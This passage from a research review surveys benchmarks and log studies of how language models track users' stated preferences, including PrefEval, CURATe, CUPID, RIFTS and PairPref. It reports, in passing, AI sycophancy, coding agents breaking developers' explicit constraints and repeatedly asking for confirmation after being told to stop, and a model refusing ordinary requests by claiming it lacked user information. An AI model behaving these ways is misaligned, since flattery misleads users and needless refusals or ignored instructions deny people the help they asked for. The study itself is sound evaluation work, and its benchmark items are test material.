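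Giving a model information about the user can increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile directly before messages designed to invite agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chat history from each of 38 students. Adding a profile drawn from that history was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable personal advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no significant change for GPT 5.1. Using what a user has said therefore doesn't always increase flattery, but researchers can't rule that out without testing for it.

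A test can separate using what the user said from flattering the user by including questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, asked factual questions with and without a stated preference, such as a liking for concise answers. They counted separately how often a model ignored the preference and how often it got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without the preference. GPT-4.1 lost 5% of its correct answers and the much smaller Mistral-7B lost 26%. Flattery doesn't explain all of these losses, since a preference for brevity can also cut short the reasoning a model needs. *PersistBench* (2026) uses separate sets of cases for irrelevant use of remembered facts, sycophancy and helpful use, so a good score on one doesn't offset a bad score on another.

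### Language models as judges

A person can check a recipe for animal products more easily than they can judge whether advice about a busy week took account of a user's anxiety. Researchers often use another language model to judge replies because they have thousands of them.

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in *PersEvalBench* by generating replies with known errors and asking whether each reply used the user's information properly, too little or too much. Two human annotators each recognised 94.4% of the replies that used it too little, as in the vegan user's case. Kimi K2.5, the best of the four model judges with published results on the same replies, recognised 63.9%. Judges often noticed a fault but got its direction wrong. Across the full benchmark, they classed 26.6% of the replies that neglected a preference as overusing one.

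The human annotators were not a perfect standard either. They flagged an average of 56.3% of the replies that overused information, while Kimi K2.5 flagged 70.0%. But Kimi K2.5 also flagged 26% of the good replies, compared with 5.5% for the humans.

Errors like these can distort a result even in a large study. If a judge catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly faults a share f of the good replies, a true failure rate p will appear as

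s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose a judge flags 64% of real failures (s = 0.64) and wrongly flags 26% of other replies (f = 0.26), which is close to Kimi K2.5's figures. A true failure rate of 10% would then appear as about 30%, and a true rate of 20% as about 34%. A change in training that doubled the failures would look like a small rise, assuming the judge's error rates stayed the same. If the new model writes longer or more polished replies, s and f may change too, and the measured rate could even move in the opposite direction from the true rate.

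Judges do better when they can compare two replies. In Liu and colleagues' tests, they picked the better reply 89.0% of the time when they saw both together, but gave it the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs when they scored each alone. The paired design suits such comparisons, though a reply can be better than the one without the remark and still not be good enough.

A judge can also make the mistake it is supposed to detect. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used GPT-4o to check replies against reference answers based on a supplied passage. One passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, so the reference answer to whether toothache can be treated at home was yes. The reply agreed and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a check of 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's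 kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. A judge that shares the tested model's defaults may accept replies that a person would reject, and a second model judge may do the same, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

### Language models as users

Some tests need a user who responds to what the assistant says, and researchers often have a language model play that part. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

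Simulated users were easier to help than real ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer says only that she needs help with a return under "Sarah". Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a user were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated users also complained less when things went wrong. A test that uses them will tend to miss an assistant's failure to ask for information, because the user has already given it.

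The bias of simulated users varies with the task and the speaker, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users overstated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

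Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the assistants rank in the same order. This matters especially when two versions of a model differ in how often they ask questions, because a simulator will answer every question, while a real person who wanted a quick dinner idea may give up after the second.

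## What records of real conversations show

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used logs of real conversations to measure how often users have to correct an assistant and how often the assistant checks with them first. They used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with OpenAI's models, collected from people who got free access in return for sharing them. Another 13,100 came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison with people, they used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the customer in tasks such as booking a restaurant.

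### Who checks and who corrects

Shaikh and colleagues sorted messages into three classes. The first class advances common ground by acknowledging the last message or asking a follow-up question. The second deals with uncertainty by asking a clarifying question or answering more than the other person asked. The third addresses a misunderstanding. If the vegan user replied "No, I don't eat meat", that would be a repair. Rephrasing her request for a dinner idea would be a reformulation, or a restart if she did it in a new chat within 30 minutes.

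GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the labelling. To check it, three of the authors labelled 30 conversations containing 108 messages. Their agreement with each other averaged a kappa of 0.71 after they discussed their disagreements. Against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over the kinds of act. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses cases or flags false ones. Only seven of the 108 messages were clarifications, and F1 on those was 0.67, so a gap of a percentage point or two between clarification rates is little evidence of a real difference.

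| Measure | People with chatbots | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Users' follow-up questions, relative to the assistant's | 15.6 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| Assistant turns that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User turns that repair or reformulate | 23% | 7% |

The last row combines reformulations and repairs because their published rates are inconsistent with the accompanying text. Shaikh and colleagues put reformulations at 5% of user turns with chatbots and repairs at 18%, but they say that restarts, at 10.7% of sessions, are more common than repairs. That would make sense if the 5% and 18% were swapped. The combined rate is the same either way. The restart rate comes only from WildChat users who had more than one session.

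Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are a third as likely as humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the users in the same chats, who have a different role from the assistant. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ clarified as rarely as the chatbots did. The much larger differences between these people and the chatbots were that the chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions, more often answered more than the user asked, and more often had to be corrected by users.

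Even those differences may come partly from the tasks. Someone booking a table has to supply a time and a place, and a short answer is usually enough. WildChat users ask for stories, code and essays, where a first draft can go wrong in many more ways. A long answer can also replace a question. An assistant that doesn't know the user's diet could offer both a chicken dish and a chickpea curry, which might suit her better than waiting for another message.

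A repair doesn't show whether the assistant ignored something the user had already said. "No, I don't eat meat" counts as a repair whether or not the user had already mentioned her diet. The 23% therefore measures friction in general, and the rate of intent-tracking failures could be far lower.

### Corrections that follow corrections

Misunderstandings tend to continue once they start. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a misunderstanding was 0.12, but it was 0.30 if the user's previous message had also done so. Success also tended to continue, as the chance that a message advanced the conversation rose from 0.32 to 0.47 after another message that did.

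One misunderstanding could cause the next, since a wrong recipe stays in the context and may influence later replies. But corrections would also cluster if some conversations were simply harder than others. Suppose that each user message has a 5% chance of being a correction in 80% of conversations, and a 40% chance in the other 20%. Corrections then make up 12% of all messages, but 28% of the messages that follow a correction, even though no correction affects the next one. That is close to the observed 30%, so an early correction is a useful warning sign of later ones but needn't be their cause.

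### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. To choose them, they trained a version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B to predict from a user's request what kind of act the user's next message would contain. This is difficult because the forecaster isn't given the assistant's reply. It scored 0.61 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini with a few examples scored 0.51. The team kept requests on which the forecaster was correct and most confident.

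The requests fall into four groups of similar size:

- The user would probably build on the answer, as with a request for advice a week before a powerlifting meet. The assistant should ask a follow-up question.
- The user would probably have to correct the answer, as with "I need to remove a heart". It should ask for clarification.
- The request is ambiguous, such as "What causes tailbone pain?" It should ask for clarification here too.
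- The user would probably need nothing more, as with a request to convert one data type to another. It should just answer.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23.2% on average. An assistant that never asked a question would score 24.0% on the test portion, because 139 of the 578 requests there call for no question. The models behaved roughly like that assistant, getting 96.1% of the requests that needed no question right and 2.2% of the rest.

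The proposed repair uses the forecaster while the assistant is running. If the forecaster predicts a correction or an ambiguity, the software adds an instruction to ask for clarification. If it predicts that the user will build on the answer, the software adds an instruction to answer and then ask a follow-up question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 24.2% to 54.5%.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. An assistant that met every request with a clarifying question would score 50.3%, because half of the test requests call for one. Most of the improvement could therefore come from asking more often, and only a little from knowing when to ask. The test also uses requests that a similar forecaster, trained on separate data, could easily classify. With ordinary requests, the assistant would presumably get the instruction at the wrong moment more often.

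A question also may not be the best reply to some of these requests, such as one for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The assistants in WildChat may have failed there because they couldn't look up current form, and a newer one with web search could answer without asking anything. RIFTS doesn't test whether users were better off after a question. Because each item is the first message of a conversation, it can measure whether an assistant asks for a missing detail, such as the user's diet, but not whether it remembers what she has already said.

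Newer models ask more clarifying questions on at least one other test. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, includes requests that call for a clarifying question. The average score on these was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%, but GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. How often a model asks depends heavily on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on *HumanAgencyBench* but under 5% on the RIFTS requests that needed clarification, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. Its *HumanAgencyBench* score also dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

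### Complaints, and failures without complaints

*WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 of users' follow-up messages from WildChat. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error. Another 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, and most of these were new requests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found much more feedback when they labelled conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a dataset from a site where people compare chatbots, they marked more than half of the later user messages as feedback, nearly all of it negative. Part of the difference is that they counted requests for something the first answer left out, such as a label on a chart's axis. Automatic labelling can also miss a lot of feedback. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages they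 had marked. Shaikh and colleagues used different labels and a different prompt, so their error rate may be lower, but they checked fewer messages.

Liu, Zhang and Choi distinguished four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the reply is wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. These categories describe how the user objected, so a complaint about something the user had already said ("I told you I'm vegan") and one about a factual error ("that's the wrong capital city") could fall into the same group.

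Many users say nothing when an assistant fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants were mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models marked a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of noticing. The 79% includes many conversations that ended after one reply, so the user sent no later message that could have contained a complaint. In longer conversations, users still gave no sign of noticing half of the failures.

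Two of their categories are close to the vegan case. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a plausible answer to a goal the user didn't have. In a "drift", the conversation moves away from the original goal, and the user's specific requirements may be lost. Two model labellers agreed fairly well on mismatches, with a kappa of 0.73, but poorly on drift, at 0.32. They chose these labels from a list of tags that models had attached to each conversation, without rereading the conversation itself. This raised their agreement with each other but doesn't show that people would agree with them.

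The share of failures that become visible also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini. After they removed two large batches of near-identical prompts, 64% of conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Skilled users brought harder tasks and pushed back more. In the most skilled users' conversations, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% in the least skilled users' conversations. Complaints about a service could therefore rise because its users had become more experienced, even if the assistant had not changed.

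Because these logs are old, Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The share of replies labelled as failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share that went ahead when they should have asked a clarifying question fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, while the share that delivered too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. The overall fall is large enough to take seriously, but the two narrower changes are much less certain because the labelling models barely agreed on them, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.10. Because each request was a single message, this test also doesn't measure whether the newer models keep track of what a user said earlier in a conversation.

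### When users object that an assistant ignored them

The most recent large logs come from coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands in a programmer's project. Programmers state many requirements as they go and tend to object when an agent breaks them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back, and to label what had gone wrong and why. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

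In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 27.0% it had misread what the developer wanted. An episode could have both labels. Misreadings often began with an underspecified request. One developer asked for pagination, and the agent added a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Constraint violations are closer to the vegan case because the developer had already said what was required. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, sometimes more than once.

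Two of the causes correspond closely to failures to track intent. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of episodes to context loss, where an agent fails to carry forward an earlier decision, for instance by going back to a design the developer had replaced. They attribute another 2.4% to cases where the agent followed a default instead of an explicit preference, as when a developer asked for a minimal script and the agent added checks for data that had already been validated.

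Together these make up at most 6.7% of the episodes, but the true share is probably higher. The largest cause, at 36.5%, is a residual category for instructions that the agent clearly received and didn't follow, and the cause of a further 26.9% could not be determined. If an agent breaks a rule from ten messages ago, a labeller has to guess whether it lost the rule or ignored it. In a sample of 100, two human experts gave the same cause labels only 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72% of the time.

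Simpler methods have more trouble separating these cases. *PersonaForge* (2026) searches users' corrections for keywords, counting "forgot", "as I said" and "again" as signs of context loss, and "didn't follow" and "I asked" as signs of an ignored instruction. "Try again" would count as context loss even if the assistant had forgotten nothing. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, counts a message as a correction if the user redirects the agent or provides missing information, though the missing information may not be the agent's fault.

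These percentages are shares of the episodes in which someone objected, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to ignore a requirement. They also leave out cases where developers fixed the code without objecting. Programmers who publish their sessions may not be typical, and a developer's rule about a file is more explicit than a passing remark about being vegan.

The overall rate of visible problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations made up a growing share of those problems, both in code editors and on the command line. The shares for faulty diagnosis and incorrect code fell. This suggests that agents improved more slowly at respecting constraints than at diagnosing problems and writing correct code, though violations did not necessarily become more frequent.

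Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, because a program can check more easily whether code passes its tests than whether an agent respected the developer's wishes. That is plausible, but their logs aren't enough to confirm it, because most sessions don't record which model was running, and the mix of agents and tasks changed over the same months. More fundamentally, the assistants in all of these logs were already tuned, and none of the logs contains a base model's reply to the same user, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison like the one Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues made.

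## Tests in which the user states a preference or a personal fact

Logs seldom show how an assistant would have answered if the user hadn't mentioned a preference or personal fact. Researchers who write the conversation themselves can pair such a remark with a later request for which the usual answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called PrefEval that works this way. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans, where a generic answer would include jazz.

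PrefEval pairs 1,000 preferences with requests on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms, for 3,000 items in total. In the first, the user states the preference explicitly in one sentence. In the second, the assistant offers several options and the user reveals her preference by accepting or rejecting some of them. In the third, she mentions it in one sentence of a conversation about something else, as the vegan user does when she asks about oat milk. Zhao and colleagues then put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the request.

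The default answer usually conflicts with the user's preference, so a suitable reply is good evidence that the model used what the user said. But the preference is relevant to every request, so the test can't detect whether a model applies preferences where they are irrelevant. It also can't show whether a model asks for missing facts, because the user has already supplied them.

Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, judged the replies. It checked whether each one went against the preference, mentioned it, invented a preference, and helped with the request. The combinations give four types of error:

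- **Preference-unaware violation.** The reply is helpful but goes against the preference without mentioning it, like the lemon chicken.
- **Preference hallucination.** The reply credits the user with a preference she doesn't have and goes against her real one.
- **Inconsistency.** The reply mentions the preference correctly and then goes against it.
- **Unhelpful response.** The reply respects the preference but gives no useful answer.

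A reply passes if it has none of these errors. The team checked 200 judgements by hand and found that 5% were wrong. The name of the first error type implies more than the judge can determine, because a model that could have stated the preference if asked gets the same label as one that had lost it.

### Whether the model lost the preference or failed to use it

With explicit preferences and no further help, accuracy fell from about 80% at the shortest distances to below 30% after five turns of unrelated chat. Beyond 30 turns it was close to zero. That looks like forgetting, but the effect of a reminder suggests otherwise. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence before the answer telling the model to consider the user's stated preference, without saying what it was. They tested three of the stronger models of the time on restaurant requests, with these results:

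| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns (about 3,000 tokens), Gemini 1.5 Pro could find the preference in most of the conversations where it had ignored it, so in those cases it had failed to apply the preference. The same was true of o1-preview even after 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens). The reminder did not help the other two models at that length, so they had probably failed to recall the preference.

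Reminders also changed the kind of error models made. Most failures without a reminder were answers that went against the user's preference without showing any awareness of it. When reminded, models more often invented preferences, or stated the right preference and then went against it. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, claiming it had no information about what the user liked.

The models did better on a multiple-choice version. In conversations of about 3,000 tokens without a reminder, six models chose the suitable option 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most models scored below 10% when they wrote their own replies in conversations of that length. However, the multiple-choice question asks for the option that fits the user's preference, so it works partly as a reminder.

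Surprisingly, adding more preferences to the conversation helped. When Zhao and colleagues inserted preferences on unrelated topics, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original one more often. In another test, adding a conflicting preference helped even more than adding an unrelated one. The conflicting preference came before the original, so the model was right to follow the original. The team guesses that several preferences together draw more attention to each. But the first result comes from a single model that was also reminded to look for preferences. The extra ones may simply have given it more to find, so it is too early to advise users to state unrelated preferences.

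### Facts that make a suggestion dangerous

Ignoring a user's allergy can do far more harm than ignoring their dislike of jazz. While preparing a test of such cases for *CURATE*, Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024) told several assistants "my father died yesterday". After two unrelated questions, they asked what to do for Father's Day. All but one suggested giving something to "your dad" or spending time with him, without mentioning the death.

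In the finished test, the user opens with four facts about herself, the first of which matters for her safety. It is a severe allergy, a severe phobia, a physical constraint or a trauma trigger. After three trivia questions, she asks about an activity that would be harmless for most people but dangerous for her. To pass, the assistant must mention the fact and take it into account, though it needn't advise against the activity if there is a safe way to do it. There are five scenarios with 337 cases each, and they differ in what other people want:

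- With nobody else involved, ten models passed 75.1% of cases on average, and the best passed 99.5%.
- When one other person wanted the dangerous activity, the average fell by 22.4 percentage points.
- With two such people it was 46.6%, and with three it was 43.2%.
- When three other people had unrelated interests, the models generally did much better than in any of the scenarios with a conflict.

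The models did worse in the last scenario, where somebody wanted the thing that would hurt the user. Many recommended Pad Thai to a user with a severe peanut allergy when the user's friend loved the dish. This shows that extra people and extra text were not the main problem.

Most of these failures occurred because the models did not apply the fact they had been given. Alberts and colleagues added a sentence to the scenario with two conflicting friends, asking the assistant to consider the user's risks, sensitivities and constraints. The average for six models rose from 47.8% to 94.6%, so they could find the fact and use it. A request to be "helpful and harmless" raised the average only to 51.5%.

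Sycophancy may explain some of the failures. The user words her questions eagerly, for example by asking whether the group should "seize this rare opportunity", and neutral wording raised the average from 47.8% to 55.3%. A yes may result from too little weight on her allergy or too much on her enthusiasm, and CURATe can't fully separate the two.

The models did not simply favour the user over her friends. When the friend had the allergy and the user wanted the meal, the pass rate of Llama 3.1 405B fell from 84.9% to 64.9%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 1.3% to 42.4%. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest average across the five scenarios, at 88.4%, but it also judged the responses. In a sample, its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers at least 96% of the time, so a large bias is unlikely.

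### Preferences that hold only in some situations

A vegan diet applies to nearly everything a person eats, but other preferences depend on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and to embrace computational ones when it is Dr. Park. An assistant that remembers both preferences can still apply the wrong one.

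CUPID contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. A language model plays the user and reveals each preference gradually through complaints about the assistant's drafts. The histories divide equally into three types. In the first, the user has already shown the relevant preference in the same situation. In the second, she also holds the opposite preference in a different situation. In the third, she used to hold the opposite preference in the same situation but has changed her mind.

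The model has to say which preference applies to the new request. Kim and colleagues break its answer and the true preference into separate requirements. Precision is the share of the model's requirements that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true requirements that the model found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of ten models, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When it received only the conversations with the same situation and preference as the new request, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding which conversations were relevant.

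The mistakes support this more clearly for DeepSeek-R1 than for Llama 3.1 405B. The team read 50 poor answers from each model. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong situation in 86% of its answers, which is a failure to judge relevance. Llama did so in 40%. In another 50%, Llama inferred only what the new request stated or common sense would suggest, which is closer to giving a default answer.

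The models could usually write a suitable reply once they knew the user's preference. Their replies scored between 7.4 and 9.7 out of 10 when the researchers told them the correct preference, compared with 4.8 to 7.7 when the models had to work it out.

Most models did better when the user had changed her mind than when she held opposite preferences in two situations. Kim and colleagues had expected changes of mind to be difficult. They found that models favoured recent conversations, which is where the new preference appears, so a model can get these cases right without understanding that anything changed.

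### How newer models compare

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before. Nobody seems to have published PrefEval, CURATe or CUPID results for the leading models of late 2026.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest PrefEval result, 44.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, before further training. That figure averages three kinds of preference task, so it isn't directly comparable with the restaurant scores. *SimGuide* (2026) gives a model a structured profile of the user and scores whether the model's plans respect that profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the maximum score on 35 of 47 tasks. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, on how well they infer implicit preferences from the daily records of 42 users, which is a different skill from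 acting on a plain statement.

Feng and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on stated preferences nearly twice as often as GPT-4o. Newer models probably neglect stated preferences less often than the 2024 scores suggest, but the evidence is too limited to say how much less. There is better evidence from recent models on the opposite error.

### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

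An assistant can over-apply a preference in several ways. Liu and colleagues describe a user who refuses to see tribute acts at concerts. When the user asks for help choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, the assistant recommends the "original" branch and compares the choice to the user's rule about concerts. In another of their cases, a user with severe social anxiety needs private one-to-one sessions and once said she would prefer a female practitioner "if possible". If she urgently needs a dermatologist and the assistant searches by gender first, it treats a mild wish as the main requirement.

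The second case shows that a preference can affect a reply to different degrees. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) therefore gives models three options: ignore a preference, let it support the reply, or let it dominate. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether an assistant keeps returning to the same preference across answers or brings up something private in the wrong setting. Such remarks can annoy people even when they are accurate. *OP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which needless personal references seemed intrusive and took more effort to read.

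PairPref, described earlier, measures this error in models from 2026. It has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. The situations within a pair differ in, for example, who the recommendation is for, how much time there is, or what the user can afford. The model receives the preference in a list of 16 remembered facts and is told to use them when relevant.

In one version of the test, the model picks from four replies. Claude Opus 5 was the most selective, choosing the reply based on the user's preference 76.4% of the time when that was right and 11.5% of the time when it was wrong. Six other models, including GPT-6 Astra, were nearly as selective, but Grok 4.6 chose the preference-based reply 57.4% of the time when it was wrong.

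The same models did much worse when they wrote their own replies. Lu and colleagues counted a pair as a success if the model used the preference only where it belonged and both replies suited their situations. The eight models succeeded on 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. Even when a model had picked the right reply for both situations in a pair, it usually used the preference in both of the replies it wrote.

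Lu and colleagues graded how heavily each reply relied on the remembered preference, from 0 to 100. In situations that called for setting the preference aside, GPT-6 Astra averaged 67.4 with the list of memories and 11.3 without it, so the remembered preference caused most of the effect.

A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the situation, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in its own replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. In the multiple-choice version, however, seven of the eight models also used the preference less often where it did apply. The instruction therefore worked partly by making models less likely to use preferences in general.

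Searching the user's memories for relevant facts can't solve this problem either. A classifier that received the preference and the request, but not the situation, applied the preference in both halves of 99.4% of pairs. A user's taste in coffee is relevant to what she should order at a coffee counter, but whether it should decide the order depends on her circumstances.

Some of PairPref's right answers are debatable. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 failed because it advised the user to skip the self-serve urn. If the user were vegan and could afford only a chicken sandwich, advice to eat elsewhere would be sensible, and with a severe allergy it would be essential. So the correct answer depends on how firmly the user holds the preference. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them and judged the replies. Two people agreed in over 99% of 200 sampled pairs on whether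 the preference applied, but the sample came from a revised set, not the one that produced the scores.

Jang and colleagues examined where models go wrong when they follow a user's preference in a reply it doesn't suit. In a test of style preferences and formal writing, they asked Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, whether each preference applied. It rejected 99% of those that didn't. When it only had to write the reply, a judge rated how strongly the unwanted preferences showed at 9.44 out of 10.

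One explanation is that the model loses the distinction between preferences that apply and those that don't as it starts to write. To test this, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes could still separate the two kinds of preference while a model was processing a request to write a reply. In the middle and later layers of one model, their area under the ROC curve was between 0.8 and 1.0.

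The team then asked models to label each preference before writing. In most settings tested, more replies followed a wrong label than departed from a correct one. Models that reason before they answer showed the same pattern. This fits the shift towards "Apply" that the team measured and helps explain PairPref's gap between choosing and writing.

Models ignored preferences in PrefEval but overused them in PairPref. PairPref's models are about two years newer, which could explain some of the difference. They also received the preference as a remembered fact with an instruction attached, which may work like PrefEval's reminder. When Lu and colleagues moved the memories into earlier turns of the conversation, the models still misused them about as often, but that comparison used the multiple-choice version and far less text than PrefEval's longest conversations. Nobody has yet run both tests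 on the same models with the same presentation, so the effects of model age and presentation remain hard to separate.

Which error is worse depends on the fact involved. Jang and colleagues argue that missing a preference only makes a reply less helpful, while using one in the wrong context can reveal sensitive information to people the user never meant to share it with. That seems right for a taste in music, but clearly not for the allergies in CURATe, because ignoring an allergy can harm the user.

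### Whether personalising makes answers less accurate

Okite and colleagues found that a user's preference can also affect answers to factual questions, which should be the same for everyone. In their test, PERG, Llama 3 70B lost 5.6% of its correct answers when given a relevant preference and 5.5% when given only irrelevant ones, such as a taste in travel or entertainment. Because irrelevant preferences did about as much harm, trying to satisfy the preference probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

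These losses may overstate the damage to the model's knowledge. The measure includes only questions the model got right the first time, so ordinary variation between replies can look like harm. When a preference was stated, replies were also less likely to include the letter of the chosen option, which the grader needed, so some may have had the right content in the wrong format.

A two-step method reduced the loss for Llama 3 70B to about 1%. The model answered without seeing the preference, and a second step edited the answer to suit the user. This helps partly because the editor starts from an answer that is already correct. The method would suit a preference for short explanations better than a vegan diet, since an editor can shorten a proof but would have to rewrite a lemon chicken recipe almost from scratch.

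PERG also complicates PrefEval's finding that more preferences help. All the models followed the relevant preference less often when Okite and colleagues mixed in irrelevant ones. PERG's preferences mostly concerned how to explain a factual answer, while PrefEval's concerned what to recommend, and PrefEval's result came from a model given a reminder. Extra facts about the user may help a model detect that the user has preferences but make it harder to identify the relevant one.

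### What low scores say about tuning

Nearly all the models in these tests were already tuned, so a low score doesn't show that tuning caused the failure. The one exception in CURATe is the base model Llama 3 70B, which passed 15.6% of cases in the easiest scenario and fewer than 2% in some of the harder ones. Its tuned version averaged 82.5% across all five scenarios. Tuning as a whole appears to have helped a great deal, though comparing a raw base model with a finished assistant has its usual limits.

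Further tuning can also help or hurt, depending on the examples. Zhao and colleagues applied SFT to Mistral 7B, using replies it had written with a reminder. It then followed preferences far more often without the reminder, even on topics absent from the training. Okite and colleagues found that Janus, a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had tuned on examples of user preferences, failed to follow the stated preference in 16% of cases. This was the worst result among the 14 models they tested, and worse than Mistral 7B's.

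## Simulations in which a request arrives over several turns

In the tests described so far, a user mentions a preference before making the request that depends on it. People also mention preferences after making a request. The vegan user might ask for a quick dinner idea, get the lemon chicken, and only then mention her diet. The assistant then has to revise its answer and may do so badly, for instance by replacing the chicken with tofu but leaving chicken stock in the sauce.

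In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale experiments in which a simulated user revealed the details of a task over several turns. Models can do these tasks when they get all the details in one message.

### The same request in one message or several

One of the tasks is a school maths problem about calculating Josh's profit on a house. He buys it for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. That adds $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.

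Each model received the problem in three forms:

- The full instruction, in its original wording and in one message.
- A list, also in one message, with the same facts reworded as short conversational points.
- Several turns. The user says that a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. The model replies after each one.

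The list serves as a control. If a model does well with the list but badly over several turns, the rewording can't be the cause.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole problem and chose which detail to reveal next, so it could answer if the model asked about repairs. Nobody told the model that more details would follow. The model could attempt an answer on every turn and got the score of its best attempt, an advantage it didn't have in the single-message versions, which allowed only one attempt. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the user had no details left.

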